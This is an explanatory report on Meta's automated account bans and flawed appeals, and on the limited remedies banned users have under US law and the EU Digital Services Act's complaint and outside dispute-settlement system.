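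The law requires landlords to set limits on how they track tenants, according to the National Law Review. But as passed, it let tenants sue only over the unlawful sale of their data, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. A tenant could not sue under that provision if her landlord used her fob log to accuse her of having an unauthorized roommate, because he would not have sold the data.

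## Meta's account bans and automated appeals

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can lock a user out before considering her objection, whereas a New York landlord who suspects an unauthorized roommate from key fob records still has to go to court to evict the tenant. Meta has admitted that some of its bans in 2025 and 2026 were mistakes, often after a journalist asked about them.

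### From a flag to a final refusal

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision," according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the New York Times.

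Meta hasn't explained what triggered the ban. Automated moderation often begins with a classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labeled as acceptable or not. It scores each new post or account for each policy, and the platform acts on scores above a threshold. If the threshold for fraud is 0.9, the platform acts on an account that scores 0.91 but not on one that scores 0.89. Lowering the threshold catches more scammers but also flags more innocent users, such as English teachers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta has also begun using large language models. These can process the written policy along with the post, which should help them distinguish a lesson about scams from a scam.

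According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Hanson learned which policy she had supposedly broken, but Meta never identified the post. She therefore had to guess what to deny.

Meta issues a strike for many violations and closes an account that accumulates enough strikes. Each strike expires after a year. Meta can also close an account after a single violation that it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, calls this the "one and done" approach in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Under this approach, one mistaken flag can be enough for a user to lose their account.

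A ban often spreads to a person's other accounts. Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In 2025 Meta accused her of sharing child exploitation material and closed six accounts she used personally and for business. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times's reporting, says that Meta had warned her shortly before about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, changed her password, sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. Sponsors who saw only 500 followers on the group's page doubted that the group had existed for 17 years.

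The Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta concluded that it had banned two by mistake, including Hanson's, and that one ban was justified. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's, and used them to break child-safety rules. Meta restored the hacked accounts but considered those bans correct. Banning a hacked account is reasonable for the first few hours, but stopping the hacker is a poor reason to keep the owner out for months, because Meta already holds the login records that could clear her.

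### Accusations of child exploitation in 2025

More than 500 people told BBC News in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them (*Angry, confused and worried about police*), and over 36,000 signed a petition with the same complaint. Many said Meta had accused them of violating its policy on child sexual exploitation. Neither number shows how many bans were wrong, because people who had broken the rules could complain too. But Meta frequently reversed bans after the BBC asked about them.

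Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas who hopes to work in juvenile justice, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta didn't tell her which post was the problem. She wondered whether its software had wrongly flagged a photo of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored her account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC raised the case.

Ryan, a former teacher in London, spent a month appealing a similar ban. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and also concluded that he had broken the rule. Meta restored his account at the end of July and apologized, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about it. He worried that the police would knock on his door.

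Meta also banned users for reasons unrelated to children. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days because of a supposed cybersecurity violation.

Meta admitted in June 2025 that a technical error had affected some Facebook Groups, but it denied a wider problem. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), complaints came from several countries, and South Korea's communications regulator asked Meta for a written explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219* also describes users who reported losing access to WhatsApp, which many people use to talk to their families and employers.

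### What Meta handed to AI in 2026

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta promised to introduce each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, the new tools caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also covered languages spoken by 98 percent of people online.

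By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wallace's (2026) *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta also laid off thousands of employees, including people who had reviewed content. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that several employees told the Guardian that AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that one who tried to raise a problem found that whole teams had disappeared.

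Sources differ on whether people or software decide appeals. The Next Web describes the refusal of Hanson's appeal as automated and says Meta announced in March that AI would handle appeals. But in that announcement, Meta says people will keep "a key role" in high-risk decisions and gives appeals of account disablement as an example. 凤凰网科技's summary of the Financial Times's reporting says human reviewers usually handle appeals. A "key role" might mean that a person reads every appeal, or that a person designs the software and checks a sample.

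Users whose appeals are refused within minutes have reason to suspect that software made the decision. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026, including a 20-year-old profile. Minutes after she appealed, Meta closed the case and barred further appeals. She then paid $14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription, thinking it would let her reach a person, but she reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had hit a limit on support requests, SmarterArticles reports. Meta hasn't said which rule she allegedly broke, so nobody outside the company knows whether the ban was a mistake.

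### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta has told its critics that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the full statement, which attributes these figures to "the latest tests" and describes them as averages. The averages may well be accurate, but a system could achieve them by being much better than human reviewers at spotting spam and worse at judging family photos.

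The figures also don't include the number of decisions. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and AI would make 870 in the same number. If AI is so cheap that Meta now makes 12,000 decisions, it would make 1,044 mistakes. Total mistakes would rise if the number of decisions grew by more than about 15 percent. One Meta employee made a similar point to the Guardian, saying that faster automation allows mistakes on a greater scale.

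Meta has published more about posts than about accounts. It reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all the content people produced in a quarter. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* summarizes figures for the third quarter of 2025 showing that about one removal in ten was wrong, or roughly 53 million across Facebook and Instagram. Both can be true, because the first figure is a share of everything people posted and the second is a share of what Meta removed. The second is more relevant to someone whose post was removed.

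The equivalent numbers for accounts are missing. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most of these are presumably fakes that software creates in bulk. But if Meta disabled two billion accounts a year and one in 100,000 belonged to an innocent person, it would wrongly ban 20,000 people a year. An outsider would also need to know how many banned users appealed, how many Meta reinstated and how long they waited to judge how well the appeals work.

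Meta told the Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts, so the cases are not evidence against the newer ones. But the 13 percent figure compares the newer tools with human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much better those tools are than the software that banned Hanson. In its reply, Meta also didn't explain why her appeal failed.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

If a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.93 for child exploitation, running it again on the same photograph will normally produce the same score. A language model's answers can vary a little between runs, but it will still tend to make the same mistake on the same image. The Oversight Board wrote that appeals are "not effective" if they put the same inputs through the same automated process.

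Suppose a Meta model wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. A reviewer who is wrong 5 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the model's mistake, would leave 50 banned. A second model that repeats half of the first model's mistakes would leave 500 banned. The second model could look nearly as accurate as the independent reviewer in a general test, because such tests contain few of the cases that the first model got wrong.

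Using a model from a different company may not solve this. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions rather than banned accounts, and there seems to be no public study of how often Meta's appeals repeat its original mistakes.

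The individual cases are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, lost a nine-year-old Instagram business account over a video in which she appeared with her daughter. Meta rejected her appeal and reversed the decision only after ABC News in Australia contacted the company, according to SmarterArticles. Ryan's case shows that human review can fail too. A moderator who has 30 seconds to review a photo labeled "child sexual exploitation" may simply agree with the label.

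New information helps an appeal more than reviewing the same information again. The Board recommends letting users explain in writing why a ban is wrong. Archer could then have said that the child was hers. An AI reviewer could also use that explanation, along with login records, but it would need a way to check the explanation, because an abuser could make the same claim.

Making accounts easier to recover also has risks, because an appeal system that accepted every claim of hacking would give some accounts to hackers. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, The Next Web reports.

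### The case for banning first

Meta has good reasons to act quickly against people who harm children. An adult messaging a 12-year-old can do serious damage in the two days a careful review might take. Once someone posts an image of abuse, other people can copy it, and removing the original later doesn't remove the copies. Federal law also requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, so Meta can't leave it up while the user appeals.

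Meta has also been too lenient. Instagram's former head of safety, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before being suspended on the 17th, according to The Post Millennial. In July 2025, Meta reported removing 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery involving children, including about 500,000 linked to the original offenders. Closing linked accounts is sensible because an abuser would otherwise switch to another one, but it also means a false accusation can remove a whole business from Meta's platforms. TechRound reports that Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram pages of a children's gym in California along with the owner's personal account.

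Automation also spares people from having to look at terrible pictures all day.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 accounts and 950 belong to abusers. If Meta waited two days for a person to check each one, 950 abusers would stay active to spare 50 innocent people a two-day lockout, which few parents would accept. Even if half the accounts belonged to innocent people, many people would still choose to suspend the accounts before checking them.

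But this reasoning justifies only a fast suspension, not a fast refusal of the appeal or permanent deletion. Once Meta has locked the account, the suspected abuser can't use it to reach anyone, so a person can take a week to review the case. If every owner of those 635,000 accounts appealed and each review took 20 minutes, Meta would need about 106 full-time reviewers for a year, and its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

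That estimate covers one policy. Scammers who run thousands of fake accounts could also file thousands of appeals, so Meta would need some way to screen them. It could ask for identification, but Carolina Are, a researcher who studies account bans, told the Oversight Board in a public comment that Meta had rejected valid documents. She said this particularly affected transgender users whose identification didn't match their profiles. Some people she studied had turned to hackers who claimed to work inside Meta and quoted prices of around $2,000.

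### What a banned American can do in court

A banned user in the United States can't rely on the First Amendment, as PragerU found when it sued YouTube. Her relationship with Meta depends mainly on terms of service that Meta wrote. Instagram's terms have sent most disputes to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides and users can't bring a class action. Facebook's consumer terms have required users to sue in California, while Meta's commercial terms have required arbitration for business use. Facebook's terms have also capped Meta's liability to a user at $100 or the amount she paid Meta in the past year, whichever is greater.

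Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, is usually a bigger obstacle. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and judges generally regard removing a post or closing an account as a publisher's decision. The section also protects a platform that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. In 2021 a California appeals court rejected a suit by Meghan Murphy, a writer Twitter had permanently banned, even though she had framed part of it as a breach of contract claim.

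Specific promises are sometimes enforceable. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block contract claims over Meta's alleged promise to act against scam advertisements, because that duty came from the contract. An American in Ault's position might make a similar argument about Meta Verified, which advertises "24/7 access to email or chat agent support." Meta could reply that a chatbot counts as a chat agent. Even if she won, a court would be more likely to order Meta to refund her $14.99 than to restore her account.

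She probably can't sue for defamation either, however serious the accusation. Defamation requires that the false statement reach someone other than the person it is about, and Meta usually sends its notice only to the user.

State legislatures have tried to give users more protection. Texas's HB 20, passed in 2021, applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. When a platform removes a post for breaking its rules, it must tell the user why and allow an appeal. It must generally decide the appeal within 14 business days. The law also forbids platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint.

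The Supreme Court considered HB 20 and a similar Florida law in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform engages in expression when it chooses what to include in a feed, and that Texas could not interfere just to get a balance of views it preferred. But the Court did not finally decide whether either law was valid, and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Those courts must ask whether requiring a platform to explain each decision would unduly burden its expression.

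That burden is shrinking. Explaining millions of removals was daunting when people had to write the explanations, but a language model can draft one in seconds. Meta already advertises an AI assistant that helps users see why the company removed their posts. An explanation could still be wrong, but the user would know what to dispute.

No user has yet benefited from HB 20's appeal duties. A trial judge blocked them in 2021, and his order was still in place when the Fifth Circuit returned the case to him in November 2024. No later ruling appears to have put the duties into force. They cover the removal of "content," so to use them, a banned user would have to argue that closing an account removes everything in it.

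| Check | Banned user in the United States | What HB 20 would add in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Usually the name of a policy, sometimes less | An explanation for each removed post |
| Evidence | Often not even the post | The notice would have to concern a particular post |
| Human decision | None guaranteed before the ban | Nothing |
| Independent review | A court or arbitrator, though Section 230 defeats most claims | The state attorney general can enforce the appeal duties, but the user can't |
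| Remedy | Meta can restore the account if it chooses | A deadline for the platform's own decision |

Some people still sue Meta. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, let Meta's own AI agent, Muse, run some of his business's Facebook pages. Meta's moderation system then flagged the agent as a suspected hacker and disabled the pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026). Thomas advertises only on Facebook and says he lost at least $25,000 in work. In November 2026 he sued Meta for $75,000 in a county court.

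Thomas's case may stay where he filed it, because a dispute between people or companies from different states can generally go to federal court only if it involves more than $75,000. Meta could still ask for arbitration or cite Section 230. Thomas's case is more sympathetic than most because Meta supplied the agent that its own software wrongly flagged as an intruder.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

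Until 2026, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's decisions about posts but not its account bans. Meta then referred a ban to the Board as a pilot. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. On June 4, 2026, the Board ruled that Meta had been right to ban the account permanently.

That result was likely because Meta picked an account whose owner had made violent threats and had already been restricted ten times. The Board never had to decide what Meta owes someone it bans by mistake. The issue of mistaken bans came up instead in the more than 750 public comments, many of them from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of child exploitation or had refused their appeals within moments.

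The Board still found problems with how Meta bans people. Meta stated on one page that a user might face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and on another that it took ten. Instagram did not temporarily suspend accounts that broke its rules. Before banning them, it only stopped them from broadcasting live, which made little difference to users who never broadcast. The Board suggested putting an account in read-only mode for a set period. A temporary penalty would also make mistakes less harmful, because even a user who lost her appeal would get her account back.

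The Board wants platforms to name the rule a user broke, disclose the role of automation, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. It also wants them to publish the number of accounts they ban under each rule. Its list does not include the number of bans they reverse on appeal, which would best show whether appeals work.

The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Meta would have had to respond to formal recommendations within 60 days, but not to follow them, according to the Oversight Board's announcement of the case. Meta welcomed the ruling and promised to respond to the Board's recommendations after reviewing them. The Board still can't take appeals from banned users, so someone like Hanson can't bring her case to it. Users in the European Union can at least try an outside appeal body.

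The journalist had also struggled to reach anyone at Meta, which reviewed the threats against her only after she complained to employees she knew. Are told the Board that the people in her research who recovered their accounts had done so through journalists or contacts with connections at Meta.

Prominent accounts get help sooner. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. Wallace reports that the account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles.

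In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts. The court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally or pay a fine of about $98,000 a day. Meta denied favoring either side, but its measures included human review within two hours whenever its software restricted one of the campaigns' advertising accounts. Two campaigns need very few reviewers, but reviewing every user's case that quickly would be expensive. A user with a locked account could tolerate a much longer wait, as long as Meta didn't delete the account in the meantime.

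## Europe's right to challenge platform decisions

Camille Hanson ran her English-teaching business from Portugal, so European Union law gave her rights against Meta that a banned American lacks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to explain a ban and to involve people in deciding the appeal. A user can also take the case to an independent body. But that body can't force the platform to restore an account, and in most disputes over banned accounts it never receives the evidence.

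### From the terms of service to an outside ruling

The EU's Digital Services Act has covered the largest platforms since August 2023 and most others since February 2024. Four of its articles matter most to a banned user.

Article 14 requires a platform's terms of service to describe how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human reviewers, and how its complaint system works, according to the European Parliament's summary. The platform must also take account of fundamental rights, such as free expression, when it enforces its terms. PragerU couldn't persuade an American court to apply constitutional rights to YouTube's rules, but Article 14 does something similar by statute. It affects nearly all moderation decisions, since 99 percent of those made in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than national or EU law, according to the European Commission's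 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons for each penalty. The platform must give the rule, the facts it relied on and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the content or made the decision. The article therefore allows a fully automated ban if the platform discloses the automation.

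Meta never identified the post that led to Hanson's ban, and this seems to fall short of what Article 17 requires. Meta often tells other users even less, saying only that they violated "a" guideline, according to *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, a German news report on account bans (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Meta told Ströbele Romero that its explanations comply with the Act.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to appeal to the platform for free. If the appeal shows that the penalty was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Otherwise it must give reasons for its refusal and tell the user about the outside bodies. Meta told Hanson that she could not request another review. That may have been true of its own process, but EU law still let her challenge the decision outside the company.

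Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with platforms to outside bodies. A national regulator certifies each body after checking its independence and expertise. The platform pays the body's fees, and the user pays nothing or a nominal amount. A decision should normally take no more than 90 days. The decision doesn't bind either side, but the platform has to engage in good faith. The user can go to court at any stage.

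People who reported someone else's post can also use Articles 20 and 21 if the platform leaves it up. Many published statistics therefore count users who want a penalty canceled together with users who want one imposed. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

### Whether AI can decide the appeal

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise appeal decisions and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means," according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The article doesn't specify how much a person has to do.

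A platform complies with Article 20 if a language model summarizes the case and recommends a result, but a reviewer reads the post and the user's explanation before deciding. If the model instead decides every appeal and a manager later checks one refusal in 100, staff are supervising the system, but software alone decided the other 99. The better reading is that this breaks the rule, because Article 20 treats supervision and the limit on automation as separate conditions, and the limit would add almost nothing if occasional checks satisfied both. A platform could reply that legislators could have required a person to decide each complaint and chose not to.

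A reviewer who approves 400 of the model's refusals an hour is harder to classify, because a person handles every case but spends only nine seconds on each. A regulator would need to know what the reviewer could see, whether she could overrule the model, and how often she did.

Platforms have a strong reason to automate complaint reviews. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports, counts about 15.3 million complaints to Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025. At five minutes per complaint, reviewing them would have taken nearly 1,300 people working full time for those six months. Meta could afford those reviewers, but they would cost far more than running a model.

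No court appears to have decided how much human involvement Article 20 requires. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether a person reviews every appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also decides it. Meta didn't answer. Fran Soza Martínez, a Berlin journalist she interviewed, clicked a link to contest his Facebook ban and saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

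### Why a 30 percent reversal rate isn't an error rate

The European Commission reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, nearly 50 million. Although the platforms supplied these numbers, internal appeals clearly get far more posts and accounts restored than the outside bodies do.

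This doesn't mean that platforms get 30 percent of their decisions wrong, because people who appeal aren't typical of everyone a platform penalizes. Suppose a platform closes a million accounts, 10,000 of them by mistake. Half of the innocent users appeal, which makes 5,000 appeals. Only one in 200 of the 990,000 rule breakers appeals, which adds 4,950. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly, they would reverse about half of the appealed bans, although only 1 percent of all the bans were wrong. The 5,000 innocent users who didn't appeal would stay banned.

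A low reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a platform's original decisions were accurate either. If a model decided those appeals and repeated half of the original mistakes, it would reverse only about 25 percent of the appealed decisions, and the platform would look twice as accurate because its appeals process had become worse.

Reversal rates vary widely between companies. By Maynard's count, in the second half of 2025 YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6 percent of the complaints it ruled on, TikTok in 46.2 percent and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5 percent. YouTube may make better decisions than TikTok, or it may review complaints less carefully. SHEIN's sellers may be sending documents that the company didn't have when it removed their listings, in which case its original decisions could have been reasonable.

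Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often file clearly unfounded ones. They did this about 1.65 million times in the same six months, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of these. Many may have involved spammers. But a platform whose software wrongly rejects someone's appeals could also wrongly classify that person as abusing the appeal system.

### Winning by default at the Appeals Centre

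Appeals Centre Europe is a certified body in Dublin that opened in November 2024, with startup money from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. After a user submits a form, staff check that the dispute is within scope and ask the platform for the post or, for a banned account, the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, they may issue a default decision, which favors the user.

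Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It found 12,400 eligible and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Of those decisions, 72 percent were defaults, made without staff seeing the content. In the nearly 3,000 cases where staff saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time.

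Users won 88 percent of all decisions if defaults count as wins, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right. A scammer whose account Meta had correctly closed would also win by default if Meta sent nothing.

Platforms reported losing 85.5 percent of the disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025, compared with 39.1 percent of internal complaints. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach the outside bodies or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently. Both are plausible, but default decisions probably explain much of the gap. The Appeals Centre issued 7,378 of them in an overlapping 12 months, which could produce a gap like this even if the platforms' own reviewers were excellent.

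The 59 percent figure is also a poor measure of unfair punishment, because about three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their account restored | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Their own post restored | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
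| Someone else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

Campaign groups sent many of the complaints about posts that platforms had left up. Three organizations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, presumably choosing posts that clearly broke the rules.

Account bans are the weakest part of the system. The Appeals Centre began accepting requests about suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026, but it could judge the content in only about 1 percent of them. The 35 percent overturn rate in those cases is better evidence than the default decisions because the Centre reviewed the posts, but platforms chose which cases to send material for. The rate for all bans would be higher if platforms responded mainly when the violation was obvious, and lower if obvious mistakes were easier to find in their records.

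The share of defaults seems to have grown as bans became a larger part of the work. From November 2024 to August 2025, the period covered by its first report, the Appeals Centre ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, and about two-thirds of those rulings were defaults, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Defaults were therefore about half of all decisions, compared with 72 percent in the later period.

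### Why platforms don't send the evidence

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram bans, or about 2 percent. Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even when the user has provided the details the platforms agreed were enough. Sometimes they send the short biography from the user's profile, which rarely helps. In other cases they argue that Article 21 doesn't cover repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, a reading the Appeals Centre considers wrong.

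YouTube objected in 2025 that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send material. It still maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments.

Some of the difficulty is real, because a large platform may store the post, the model's score and the user's earlier violations in separate systems. Some bans also don't depend on a post. Soza Martínez lost two Instagram accounts because they were linked to his banned Facebook account, so there may have been no offending Instagram post to send. But Meta could still have sent the record of the link and the reason for the Facebook ban. Platforms that can act on evidence within seconds should also be able to keep a copy for six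 months.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes similar problems at smaller certified bodies. It lists nine bodies in eight member states, and five of those bodies had published reports. Austria's RTR had problems in about 44 percent of its admissible cases, which it blamed on a complicated process for joining the platforms' systems. Another body, CEAH, sometimes received only short, standardized replies. Hungary's OPVT had a dedicated connection to the platform it dealt with most, but technical faults disrupted it throughout 2025.

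Platforms have little financial reason to put more work into finding evidence, because they pay the outside body's fee whether they win or lose. A platform that ignores a case at the Appeals Centre gets a default decision, but it doesn't have to comply. An ordinary court, by contrast, can issue an enforceable judgment against a defendant who ignores a case.

### What happens after the ruling

The best evidence on whether platforms follow rulings comes from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin. Its first report analyzed 8,749 proceedings from all 27 EU countries, involving TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest, according to User Rights' *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*. User Rights found 4,281 of them inadmissible. Eder and colleagues use the report to compare platforms in two ways. They have an interest in the system's growth, because two of the five work for User Rights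 and the others work for Tremau, which sells moderation software. But they also report results that make the system look weak.

| Measure | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's final handling matched what User Rights recommended | About 90% | About 13% |
| The user got what they asked for | 69% | Under 7% |

The measures differ because the first includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Suppose User Rights agrees with a platform in 10 of 100 cases and rules for the user in the other 90. A platform that ignores all 90 rulings still scores 10 percent on the first measure, but zero on the second. Meta's 13 percent therefore doesn't mean that it obeyed 13 percent of the rulings against it.

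TikTok's better result shows that a large platform can make the process work. Raphael Kneer of User Rights said TikTok had been surprisingly cooperative from the start, according to *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* (2026), an article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung. Before ruling on a dispute, User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8 percent of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

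Defaults affect User Rights' results too. In disputes over restricted content where the platform was supposed to provide the material, 66 percent of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of these favored the user. User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of all concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review.

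Individual rulings can have an effect. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, then accepted the Appeals Centre's ruling that the user's post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, about three months after he complained. But of more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from the three hate speech groups, the Appeals Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had followed. It doesn't receive consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions in other cases.

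Few people take their disputes to outside bodies, which received 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Many users probably don't know the bodies exist. The Appeals Centre and other bodies asked TikTok in July 2025 to inform its users more clearly. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, then didn't reply when they followed up in December.

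### Accusations the Appeals Centre can't review

The Appeals Centre doesn't take disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright. Many of the people who contacted the BBC said Meta had wrongly accused them of child exploitation, and a European in that position can't ask the Centre to review the accusation. Someone whose account hackers used to post illegal material can't appeal there either. Hungary's body has also rejected cases about accounts suspended after hacking, because it couldn't identify a separate decision to review.

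There are sensible reasons for both exclusions. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most countries, so a platform can't simply email them to a private office in Dublin. A reviewer has to establish who owns a hacked account before returning it, which takes login records and identity documents rather than knowledge of moderation policy.

The platform's label decides whether a case is eligible, even if the label is wrong. A holiday photograph of two adults in bikinis is legal to look at, but once a platform has classified it as child exploitation, an outside reviewer can't know that it is harmless without opening it. Several European countries have child protection hotlines whose staff are allowed to examine such images. One of these hotlines could check the disputed photograph and report only whether it shows abuse, and the Appeals Centre could then handle the rest of the case.

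The Appeals Centre received about 9,000 suspension requests that were outside its scope or lacked information. It hasn't published how many involved child exploitation or hacking, so it's unclear how many people this gap affects. Users can try another certified body with a different scope, or go to court.

Hanson was luckier because Meta accused her of fraud, and the Appeals Centre had started accepting fraud disputes in December 2025, three months before her ban. But Meta would probably not have sent the evidence, and she would have waited about two months for a ruling that Meta could ignore.

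| Check | What the Act gives a banned user | Weakness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A clear and specific statement of the rule and the facts | Some notices don't name the rule |
| Evidence | A statement of the facts relied on, with no express right to a copy of the post or log | Platforms rarely give it to the Appeals Centre either |
| Human decision | Nothing before the ban, but an appeal that isn't solely automated | Nobody has defined how much a person must do |
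| Independent review | A certified body or a court | The Appeals Centre excludes some of the most serious accusations |
| Remedy | A duty to reverse unjustified bans on internal appeal | Outside rulings don't bind the platform |

### Enforcement against Meta

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta didn't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The complaint forms on Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain their appeals or attach evidence.

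Meta has agreed to fix this by adding a text box and letting users attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The European Commission made the commitments legally binding on November 30, 2026, and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission can fine a company that breaks binding commitments.

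The change could make appeals considerably better, even if software reads them first, because users could submit new evidence such as a receipt, a passport or a police report about hacking. But the announced commitments don't specify who will read the files. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who reviews the evidence and how much of the work it automates. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that she also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her group recorded more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Most of the people who sought its help described their efforts to use the Act as largely unsuccessful, though they aren't a representative sample.

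The Commission has closed this part of the case but did not find that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. It told Ströbele Romero that it would keep monitoring the company and could open new proceedings. For now, the Commission has no open case on Meta's moderation decisions or complaint routes. The rest of the investigation continues, including the parts on political content and deceptive advertising, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

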